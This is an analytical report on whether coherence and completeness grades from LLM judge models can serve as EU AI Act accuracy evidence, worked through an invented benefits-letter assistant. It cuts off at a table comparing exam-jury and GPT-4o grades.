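# Construct validity of automated quality scores used as compliance evidence

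## How a language model's grade ends up in a compliance file

An automated quality score is a grade that one language model gives to the output of another AI system. Developers use these grades because human marking is slow and expensive. A chatbot can produce ten thousand answers overnight, and few companies can pay experts to read them all. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which misses much of what makes free text good or bad. So developers write out a criterion, such as clarity or completeness, and prompt a capable language model to grade answers against it. This language model is called a judge model, and researchers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge". The number or label the judge model returns for one criterion is a quality score, and so is the average of those numbers over a test set.

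Developers mostly use quality scores to choose between versions of a product, but some companies now also file them as evidence that a system satisfies the law. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help authorities decide on public benefits, to be accurate and robust. An amendment of July 2026 applies these duties to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Whether a grade for good writing can count as evidence of accuracy is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for mental tests.

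### From prompt to grade

In an invented example, a public authority uses an assistant to draft housing benefit decisions. The assistant reads an application and writes a letter that grants or refuses the benefit, with the amount and the reasons. Its provider, the company that built it, runs 2,000 test applications through it and sends each resulting letter to a judge model.

The judge model receives one long prompt. A typical one, from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), opens by casting the model as "a fair judge". It then gives the task that the first system had to carry out, the response to grade, and the rubric, which is the written criterion with its rating scale. The model must write feedback first and then an integer from 0 to 4. It produces both by predicting the next piece of text, and a script then extracts the number. A second run on the same response can therefore produce a different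 number. For the paper, two small models graded 1,000 responses, 30 times each.

Software companies also supply ready-made judges. The coherence evaluator in Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* takes a query and a response, and returns a score from 1 to 5, a one-sentence explanation and a pass or fail label. The default pass mark is 3. Microsoft presents it as a measure of writing quality, "independent of factual correctness", and warns that scores may be less reliable for very short responses. It currently supports only English. If the benefits provider used it, the query would be the application and the response would be the letter. The evaluator would not receive the housing benefit regulations or the amount a caseworker had calculated.

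Other judge models receive additional material, such as a reference answer, which is a text that someone has already accepted as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a separate format, reference-guided scoring, and recommends it for factual tasks, where the judge model may be unable to supply the correct answer itself. Among the built-in evaluators listed in *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents*, part of the help pages for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, "similarity" needs a reference answer, while "coherence" does not.

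Another option is to give the judge model a checklist for each question. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the AI Act, has the judge mark each of an answer's correctness criteria pass or fail, and the prompt forbids it to question the criteria. Whoever wrote the checklist has already told the judge what a correct answer contains, so it only has to look for that in the answer, whereas a judge asked only for a coherence grade gets no such information.

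Once every letter has a grade, the provider averages the 2,000 grades. Suppose the mean coherence is 4.6 out of 5, and 94% of the letters score 4 or higher. The grades could be 1,320 fives, 560 fours and 120 threes. With Microsoft's default pass mark, the same letters would have a pass rate of 100%, so a reader of the file needs to know the cut-off as well as the percentage. Summaries also omit individual verdicts. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* describes a summary screen with a histogram of the scores and the judge model's explanations for the first five prompts. The remaining explanations are in a separate report.

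This section concerns judges that grade one answer at a time, which researchers call pointwise scoring or direct assessment. A pairwise judge instead reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use pairwise judgements to collect preferences and rank models, but *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pointwise scoring matters when someone needs a calibrated absolute judgement. Regulators need that kind of judgement because one draft of a refusal letter can be better than another even when both get the applicant's income wrong.

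### Construct, reliability, validity

In testing theory, a construct is a quality that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as the coherence of a letter. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a stated construct.

A score can be reliable without being valid. A judge model that gave every letter a 5 on every run would be perfectly reliable but would measure nothing. Nagl (2026) notes in passing in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, that "consistency is not validity". Microsoft tests its own judges for the two properties separately. It reruns identical inputs to see whether the score changes, and it compares the scores with human judgements.

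### The route into the file

Credo AI sells software in which companies register their AI systems and keep evidence that they have dealt with the risks. Companies file this evidence under controls, which are measures they commit to. An integration with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, adds 19 controls, each tied to one Microsoft evaluator. Credo AI describes the control MSFT-COHERENCE as using the coherence evaluator to "establish and apply performance testing and validation framework".

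A developer copies a short script from Credo AI, enters the name of a judge model (the example is gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model) and points the script at a file of outputs. The script starts the grading and sends the result to both the developer's Azure project and the evidence requirement in Credo AI. A compliance officer who opens the control then finds a coherence grade filed under performance validation.

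Credo AI does not equate coherence with accuracy here, and Article 15 does not appear in the set-up instructions. The same performance heading covers seven other controls, several of which compare outputs with reference texts. Separate controls under "information quality assurance" cover groundedness, which is whether a response keeps to its source material. With these controls, a careful customer could put together a much better file than one containing only a coherence score.

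Marketing claims are bolder. In their launch post, *Credo AI Collaborates with Microsoft to Accelerate Trustworthy AI*, Singh and Panigrahy (2025) promised governance teams "structured, validated technical evidence" and named the EU AI Act among the standards customers could track. They did not explain who had validated the evidence, or against what. They singled out evaluators for groundedness, hallucination (invented facts) and bias. The post ends with a notice that it is not legal advice.

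Microsoft published its own account of the same exchange on the same day. Governance staff define what a system must show, Azure AI Foundry matches each requirement to an evaluator, and the results return to the governance platform. Sameki (2025) writes in *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down* that compliance officers can use the platform to "track, audit, and collaborate on next steps", which may include approving a deployment. The partner platforms were Credo AI, its competitor Saidot and Microsoft's own Purview Compliance Manager, where a company can tag evidence with the regulatory control it supports. Sameki claims that the tools help companies comply, but does not promise that a given score establishes compliance.

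Microsoft has not changed the text of that post since it appeared, and Credo AI was still advertising the integration in July 2026, when Panigrahy (2026), in *Credo AI Joins the Microsoft for Startups Pegasus Program*, announced plans to extend its governance tools to AI agents. Microsoft has gone further with Purview. Ranganathan (2025), in *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents*, introduced "one-click assessments" of agents against the AI Act and other standards. However, a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025) still listed the Purview integration as "in development" on 26 August 2026, with general release moved from August to October.

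Advice to customers shows the step from measurement to legal duty most clearly. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft environments, argues that a paragraph about taking accuracy seriously will not satisfy the EU AI Act, and that automated measurements are stronger because they give "repeatable evidence" (*Managing and monitoring your EU AI Act compliance with Compliance Manager*, last updated in August 2026). Repeatability makes the evidence reliable, but the argument also needs it to be valid. Rencore does warn readers about a misleading score, but it means Compliance Manager's own score, which tracks how many compliance tasks a company has completed.

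FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, takes a more cautious approach in its AI governance framework. *Using large language models for automated evaluation*, part of that framework, lists judge models as a control in their own right. It also requires the company to validate the judge against human experts, and recommends that people review a random sample of the outputs that passed.

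In experimental systems, a judge model can grade outputs directly against the law. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, a research framework in which a panel of judge models scores live outputs on criteria such as transparency and data protection. The software keeps a running compliance score, which is a weighted sum of these scores, and can withdraw a model that falls below the minimum on any criterion. Dussert tested four judge models on 49 annotated cases and found agreement with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1%. The judge models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a leading model would perform.

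### Another "coherence score"

Director-AI checks a language model's responses before users see them and blocks those that score too low. Its "coherence score", which runs from 0 to 1, shares only its name with Microsoft's measure. Its developers map the score to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. The score combines whether a response contains contradictions with how far it departs from facts retrieved from a database that the operator supplies. Director-AI computes the score with a natural-language-inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, so it is not a judge model in the sense used here.

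The two scores can easily differ for the same letter. A well-organised refusal that cites an income limit found nowhere in the regulations could get a 5 from Microsoft's evaluator, while Director-AI should give it a lower score. A jumbled letter with the right limit could score poorly on Microsoft's evaluator and well on Director-AI. A reader who finds "average coherence" in a compliance file therefore needs to know which tool produced it.

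Director-AI's measure is closer to accuracy, but it has gaps too. Director-AI's *EU AI Act Compliance Reporting* describes an automatic Article 15 report with a section headed "Accuracy Metrics (Article 15(1))". This section gives the average coherence score and an "overall hallucination rate", the fraction of responses the tool rejected, with a 95% confidence interval. If the tool rejected 40 letters out of 2,000, the report would give a rate of 2% and an interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for letters the tool wrongly blocked or let through. There can be many of these. On LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,000 fact-checking examples, Director-AI's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported statements) is 75.6%. The database can also be out of date, a risk that Director-AI's developers list in their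 own sample report.

They call the program "a hallucination guardrail, not a full compliance platform" and say that it does not cover bias, toxic content or conformity assessment (the formal check before a high-risk system goes on the market). They tell users to state these limits in their documentation. The reporting guide, however, offers the Article 15 paperwork with "No manual effort. No consultants." Both guides still give the old deadline of 2 August 2026.

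### Grading the paperwork

In every case so far, a machine grades what an AI system produces. Researchers have also asked language models to grade compliance documents, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about quality scores. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some of which deliberately violated one article of the AI Act. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that it complied. Ten language models then did the same task.

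The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert rating on all but 7 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Article 15 was one of the two articles they disagreed on most.

These results concern how well a model reads a description of a system. The fictional systems produced no outputs to check, so a model could match the experts perfectly on this task and still be unable to tell whether a benefit letter states the right amount. Marino and colleagues invented their documents partly because companies have published almost no real AI Act documentation. For the same reason, outsiders cannot count how many providers file coherence scores. The vendors' own material shows only that scores can end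 up in compliance files this way and that companies promote the practice.

### The benefits assistant's filing

The provider of the benefits assistant does this in its technical documentation. Under accuracy and robustness, it reports the mean coherence score of 4.6, the 94% of letters rated 4 or higher, and a completeness score from the same judge model. It concludes that the assistant meets Article 15.

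Suppose one of the 1,880 highly rated letters concerns a tenant who earns €1,240 a month, but the assistant swapped two digits and read €1,420. The letter states the incorrect income, cites a limit of €1,300, refuses the benefit because the income is above the limit, and explains how to appeal. The letter is coherent and complete, but the tenant loses money they are legally entitled to. Whether the judge model lowers the grade depends on whether it had the payslip and whether the rubric required it to check the income.

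A judge model gave these letters high marks for coherence and completeness, and the provider infers from this that the assistant is accurate and robust in the sense of Article 15. That inference holds only if letters like the tenant's are rare among the highly rated ones and stay rare when applications are messier than the 2,000 in the test.

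## What the EU AI Act means by accuracy and robustness

The benefits assistant counts as high-risk because it helps a public authority decide who gets an essential benefit. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, describes a closely similar system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. That system is high-risk even though it only recommends. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must then review the reports, is exempt. The benefits assistant's provider could not use that exemption because the assistant applies the eligibility rules and proposes an outcome.

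The provider therefore has to satisfy Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and related duties on testing (Article 9), instructions for users (Article 13) and documentation (Annex IV). The July 2026 amendment changed when these duties apply but not the wording of the four provisions.

### What the provider must achieve

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The article does not define accuracy. In machine learning the word usually means the share of predictions that are correct, but the Act uses it more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), points to the Commission's instructions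 to the European standards bodies. In them, the Commission describes accuracy as a system's capability to do the task it was designed for and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy.

The provider's description of the system partly determines what its task is. Under Recital 74, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art and on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider sells the assistant as a tool for drafting housing benefit decisions, its accuracy is its ability to draft the right decision.

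Consistency over the lifecycle matters because the right decision can change. If the income limit rises in January and nobody updates the assistant, a test from October no longer describes its accuracy in February.

In Article 15(4), robustness means resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, an applicant may upload a blurred payslip, or a population register may be offline. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup plans, against such problems. Deliberate manipulation, such as altering a document to mislead the model, falls under the article's separate paragraph on cybersecurity.

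Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. If the assistant learned from past decisions, including its own drafts that caseworkers had signed without checking, its misreading of a rule could enter the training data and become harder to correct. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The duty does not apply to an assistant that does not continue to learn after release.

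### What the provider must test and write down

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing before a system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The benefits assistant's pass rate for coherence depends on the cut-off. Because Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance, a provider may not wait to see the grades and then choose the cut-off that gives the better pass rate.

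The public authority receives instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the Act, these must state the level of accuracy the authority can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Recital 74 urges providers to present this information without misleading statements. A caseworker who found "4.6 out of 5" under the heading "Accuracy" might reasonably conclude that the assistant gets 92% of cases right, although nobody has measured how many it gets right.

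Regulators can ask for the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, among them:

- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and for potentially discriminatory impacts
- the main characteristics of the test data, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the overall expected accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system will be used
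- a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific system

The last item takes up only one line in the annex, but it is the most important one for quality scores. None of these provisions specify a metric or a number, so the provider may file a coherence score, but it must also explain why coherence is an appropriate measure of performance for a system that decides benefit claims.

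It may be a long time before anyone outside the company reads that explanation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers can assess their own conformity, and that national authorities supervise them once the system is on the market.

### Dates and standards

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers cited late standards and late national authorities.

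Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the provider first sells the benefits assistant in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it first sells the assistant in January 2028, it must comply from the day of sale.

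The missing standards are supposed to explain how to meet the requirements in practice. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and providers may choose whether to use them. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a system that complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Without such a standard, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail how it has met each requirement.

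Progress has been slow, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. The formal vote on EN 18286, a standard for quality management, closed on 11 June 2026. At that point the catalogue of the standards seller iTeh Standards (2026) listed its publication date as 4 August and marked it "Not Harmonized", so it did not yet carry the presumption of conformity. In any case, EN 18286 concerns how a provider organises its work, so a provider could meet the standard and still build an inaccurate assistant.

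The standards bodies first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one draft, prEN 18229-2. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector.

Even the finished standard is unlikely to contain a pass mark for benefit letters. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The centre wanted standards to set criteria that make a provider's choices "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect the standard to support procedure but leave the hard value judgements to providers and, later, to enforcement agencies.

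Other guidance is available, but it does not carry the presumption. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides to the high-risk requirements, with separate volumes on accuracy and robustness. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models. The benefits provider could use it to produce better evidence, but NIST does not require a particular level of accuracy either.

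### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

The provider must therefore decide for itself what to measure and what result is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to compute them on, and where to set the threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each looks technical but determines which errors and whose losses are acceptable.

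Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

The same can happen with housing benefit. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 test applicants are entitled to the benefit and 400 are not. An assistant that granted every application would be right 80% of the time. Two more realistic versions of the assistant each make 80 errors, so both have an accuracy of 96%. Version A refuses 40 entitled applicants and approves 40 who are not entitled, while version B refuses 76 and approves 4. Version B therefore leaves almost twice as many entitled applicants without money they are owed.

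The provider could weight the errors differently. If a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, version A has a penalty of 240 and version B a penalty of 384. Choosing a factor of five is a moral judgement about rent arrears and public money. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any factor assumes that such harms can be traded against each other, which some ethicists dispute.

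Combining several metrics into one can hide the difference again. A popular combination is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of grants that were correct, and recall is the share of entitled applicants who received a grant. Version A has 97.5% for both, so its F1 score is also 97.5%. Version B has a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 95.3%, which gives a nearly identical F1 score of 97.4%.

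Mixing quality scores into the total makes this worse. An assistant that gets the amount right in 85% of letters and passes the coherence check in 99% averages 92%, the same as one that gets the amount right in 95% and passes the coherence check in 89%. Most tenants would prefer the second assistant. Reporting each metric separately avoids the problem, although the provider must then set a threshold for each one.

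The choice of test data determines which groups' errors can be detected. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants are self-employed, with incomes that vary from month to month. If the assistant is right for 97% of the employees and 70% of the self-employed, its overall accuracy is still 95.7%. Reporting accuracy for specific groups, as Annex IV requires, would expose the gap if the test set contains enough people from each group. With 100 self-employed applicants, the 95% confidence interval around that 70% runs from about 60% to 78%. There might be only six self-employed single parents, which is too few for a useful estimate of the assistant's accuracy for them.

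Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps chosen characteristics in the same proportions as in the full data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once, and that a sample can match the full data on each characteristic but not on their combinations. Less obvious characteristics matter too. A test set of clean, typed applications would overstate the performance of an assistant that mostly receives photographs of crumpled payslips.

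The assistant may go into use only if it meets the threshold. Human performance is the obvious comparison, but the provider would have to choose between the average caseworker and the best one. The right threshold also depends on the assistant's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma detector should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that lower performance might be acceptable if it only complements visits to a general practitioner. On this reasoning, an assistant whose letters go straight to tenants needs a stricter threshold than one whose drafts a caseworker checks against the file.

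Article 9's phrase "probabilistic thresholds" suggests that the limit should take account of chance. Suppose the provider decides in advance that the assistant may wrongly refuse at most 1% of entitled applicants. In the test it wrongly refuses 16 of 1,600, exactly 1%. But the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.6%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. For the whole interval to fall below 1%, the assistant could make no more than 8 wrong refusals. The Act does not specify whether the observed rate or the whole interval must meet the limit, so the provider should state which it will use before the test.

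### Working definitions for the benefits assistant

For the benefits assistant, accuracy can be defined as the share of letters that give the correct outcome, amount and reasons under the regulations in force on the date of the decision. The test applications must represent those the authority receives, and qualified caseworkers who have not seen the assistant's letters must determine the correct answers. The provider reports wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and wrong amounts separately, breaks them down by group, and compares them with limits it set before testing.

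Under this definition, the letter to the tenant whose income the assistant misread as €1,420 is an error, specifically a wrongful refusal, regardless of its coherence grade. A clumsy letter is accurate if the outcome, amount and reasons are right. If it is so clumsy that the tenant cannot tell how to appeal, it is defective, but the provider should report that defect as something other than inaccuracy.

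Robustness is the degree to which the assistant keeps that accuracy when applications or connected systems contain foreseeable errors, faults or inconsistencies, such as a blurred scan, contradictory payslips, or a register that fails to respond. The provider has to test each of these conditions, because a high average on ordinary applications doesn't show how the assistant handles them. If the assistant cannot establish the right answer, it should pass the case to a caseworker instead of drafting a decision. The provider also has to report how many cases the assistant hands over, because an assistant that handed over every difficult case would look very robust.

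## What coherence and completeness scores measure

The meaning of the benefits provider's coherence and completeness scores depends on the instructions given to the judge model. Microsoft and Amazon both publish their judge instructions. In these rubrics, coherence refers to how well the parts of a text fit together, while "completeness" refers to two different constructs, only one of which has much to do with truth.

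### Coherence

Microsoft's descriptions of coherence vary. The documentation for its evaluation service separates writing quality from factual correctness and defines coherence as "the logical and orderly presentation of ideas", which lets a reader follow the writer's train of thought. *CoherenceEvaluator Class*, a help page for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET software, instead describes readability, user-friendliness and text that "reads naturally". These constructs differ slightly, since a tax statute can be logical but hard to read.

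The .NET judge's full prompt is public in the source file *CoherenceEvaluator.cs*. The judge receives a question and an answer, and awards one to five stars for how well the sentences "fit together and sound naturally as a whole". It must also consider the answer's "overall quality", which the prompt doesn't define. In one of the prompt's five example ratings, an answer about the benefits of exercise says that exercise improves your mood, a workout helps you sleep, and trees are green. All these statements are true, but the answer gets three stars because the trees have nothing to do with exercise. None of the five examples is a well-written but false answer, so the judge gets no guidance on how to grade one.

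Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls its metric "logical coherence". AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* gives the prompt for one of the judge models that customers can choose. The judge sees the original request and the response, and works through five points:

1. It looks for contradictions within the response, or with earlier turns of the conversation.
2. It looks for false conclusions, skipped steps and other gaps in the reasoning.
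3. It grades the reasoning and accepts the claims, "as if the premises were true".
4. It keeps coherence apart from correctness, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning loses marks.
5. If the response only presents facts and draws no conclusions, it automatically gets the top mark.

The judge then picks one of five labels, from "Not at all" to "Yes". The software converts the label to a number from 0 to 4 and normalises it.

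The refusal based on the misread income of €1,420 scores well on this rubric because it follows from that figure. A judge might still notice the payslip in the application and mark the letter down under the second point, but the third point gives it a good reason not to. AWS has a separate metric, faithfulness, which marks a response down if it contradicts the material in the request. That metric ought to catch the swapped digits, but the provider's file does not include it.

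The two companies' scores can also conflict. The answer about exercise and green trees draws no conclusions, so under AWS's fifth point it should get full marks.

### Two kinds of completeness

AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* defines completeness as how well a response "answers every question in the prompt". If the customer supplies a reference answer, the judge also considers it, which changes the construct the score measures.

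Without a reference answer, the judge model assesses whether the response deals with the main request at a suitable level of detail. AWS instructs it not to penalise minor omissions or reasonable assumptions that fill gaps in the question. For factual questions, it should check that the response includes the requested information "accurately and completely", but it has only the request and its training to check against. A benefit letter that states an outcome, an income, a limit and a way to appeal answers every part of the question, and it would look just as complete with different figures.

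When given a reference, the Opus 4.5 judge checks whether the response is missing any of the reference's key points. The scale runs from none of the necessary information to all of it. A letter that omits the tenant's correct entitlement should lose marks, because the reference includes it.

Microsoft describes its own reference-based metric, response completeness, as measuring recall, and pairs it with groundedness as the measure of precision. Suppose the reference letter makes ten statements, and the assistant's letter includes nine of them and adds three invented ones. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, and its precision is 9/12, or 75%. A score that measures only recall would not reflect the invented statements.

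A reference-based judge may give a high score even when some of the statements it checks are wrong. The prompt in *CompletenessEvaluator.cs*, another of Microsoft's .NET files, defines completeness as both including the necessary statements and getting them right. Its example of a 4 out of 5, "Mostly Complete", matches a five-sentence reference except for one sentence. Where the reference recommends proper hydration and moderate exercise, the response says that staying healthy requires a "keto diet and rigorous athletic training". By the same standard, a benefit letter with the wrong amount could get a 4 if everything else in it was right.

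The choice of judge model also affects what a completeness score measures. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, the prompt for completeness with a reference instructs the judge to "Focus on completeness, not accuracy or truthfulness", and to assess whether the output addresses the request even if its information is incorrect. The judge receives the reference, but none of the eight questions it must answer mentions the reference. A provider that switched from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.5 would be measuring something different under the same metric name, and its scores could change even if the text being scored did not.

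AWS also offers a metric called correctness, with three grades. If there is a reference, a response that matches it counts as correct "even if it is missing explanations or is not truthful". The metric then measures agreement with the reference, even when the reference is wrong. If a caseworker wrote the reference letters with last year's income limit, an assistant that repeats the old limit gets full marks and one that applies the new limit fails. In the version without a reference, AWS still tells the judge model that a correct response contains the same information as "the reference response" but doesn't supply one, so the judge has to rely on its training.

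Experts sometimes disagree about what the reference should be. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They largely agreed where the grading rules specified a reading, but where the rules did not specify one, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and none of the models adopted the minority's. A benefits provider that polled several judge models could therefore get a unanimous verdict on a question that divides caseworkers.

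### Four letters

Four invented letters show how these constructs differ. Suppose the income limit is €1,300, up from €1,200 last year, or €1,450 for anyone caring for a disabled child. The first three letters are replies to the same tenant, who earns €1,240 and is entitled to €180 a month.

- **Letter A** grants €180 and explains why in good order.
- **Letter B** applies last year's limit of €1,200 from beginning to end and refuses.
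- **Letter C** grants €180, but it opens with the appeal deadline, gives the income twice and jumps between topics.
- **Letter D** goes to a different tenant, who earns €1,380 and cares for a disabled child. It states the income, the ordinary limit, the refusal and the right to appeal, and leaves out the exception for carers.

A judge that followed the rubrics exactly would grade them roughly as follows. Real judges also mix up their criteria.

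| Letter | Accurate? | Microsoft coherence | Completeness, no reference | Completeness, correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | high | high | high |
| B | no | high | high | low |
| C | yes | low | high | high |
| D | no | high | high | low |

Coherence distinguishes only letter C from the others, and C is accurate. Completeness scored without a reference doesn't distinguish between any of the letters. The last column matches accuracy, but someone had to work out the right answer, including the exception in letter D, before filling it in. Four hand-picked letters can't show how often each kind occurs.

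Letter B is probably the most worrying, because its error would repeat. An assistant with the old limit in its database refuses every tenant who earns between €1,200 and €1,300. If 90 of the 2,000 test applicants fall in that band and would otherwise qualify, it wrongly refuses all 90, and the mean coherence score can stay at 4.6.

Coherence is logically tied to truth in one respect, because a letter that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement. If it gives the tenant's income for the same month as €1,240 in one paragraph and €1,420 in another, at least one figure is wrong. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to send a letter back. The absence of contradictions proves much less, since a letter can be consistent and false in every line. A contradictory letter may still count as accurate here if the contradiction concerns the office's opening hours and the outcome,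 amount and reasons are right.

### Does coherence make truth more likely?

A provider could still make the weaker claim that coherence raises the probability of truth. In the philosopher C. I. Lewis's classic example from 1946, several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, and the best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true. Erik Olsson, a critic of the idea that coherence can justify beliefs, reviews the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

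Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, put the idea into a formula. Let *a* be the probability of a statement before anyone reports on it. Each source affirms the statement with probability *p* if it is true and *q* if it is false, and *x* = *q*/*p*. If *n* independent sources all affirm the same statement, its probability becomes

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*xⁿ*)

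Say a caseworker thinks there is a 20% chance that a tenant's income is below the limit. The employer, the bank and the tax office each confirm a true statement 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, so *x* is 0.25. One confirmation raises the probability to 50%, two to 80%, and three to 94%.

Coherence also makes reports more likely to be true when they overlap only partly. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a body in Tokyo, on a map of 100 equally likely squares. In the first case, one source names squares 41 to 60 and another names 51 to 70. In a second, more coherent case, the sources name squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. Both pairs overlap on squares 51 to 60. With *x* at 0.25, the probability that the body is in those ten squares is about 52% in the first case and 63% in the second.

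So the defence is right about witnesses, provided the sources are at least partly reliable and are independent of one another, given the facts. If they answer at random, *p* equals *q*, *x* is 1, and the formula returns *a* no matter how many sources agree. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that independence alone would be enough, but Olsson proved within the standard probabilistic framework that if no single report changes the probability of the statement, independent reports that agree don't change it either. If the sources aren't independent, for example because the bank copies the employer's figure, the bank's confirmation leaves the probability at 50%.

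The sentences of a benefit letter fail the independence condition. A language model writes each sentence based on the earlier ones, so once it has written €1,420, the comparison with the limit and the refusal follow from that figure. The letter's three consistent statements therefore depend on a single reading of one payslip. The provider also can't assume that the assistant is reliable, because the file is supposed to establish that.

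Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent set of reports is more probable, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable and all else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets in which one set is more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. The set that a measure ranks as more coherent is therefore less probable at some level of reliability, whichever set that is.

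Some philosophers still defend a link between coherence and truth. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence implies an increase in the probability of truth, though Olsson replies that the increase may be modest. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that, for most established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Hartmann and Trpin, in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that they find to be a particularly good indicator of truth. These defences may well succeed for the coherence that philosophers study, which is mutual support between statements, calculated from probabilities. A judge model that gives star ratings for how natural sentences sound together does not calculate that support.

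A provider could still apply the witness argument by comparing the letter with outside sources. If the payslip, the tax record and the letter all give €1,240, and the assistant saw only the payslip, the tax record is additional evidence for that figure.

### An exam graded twice

A Polish study shows how far a judge model's grades for legal writing can depart from those of experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model, in the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set case under the same time limit as the human candidates. The official exam jury graded the three judgments. GPT-4o also graded them, using the correct legal analysis and a rubric based on the jury's criteria.

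| Author of the judgment | Legal substance (of 90): jury / GPT-4o | Language (of 10): jury / GPT-4o | Total: jury / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

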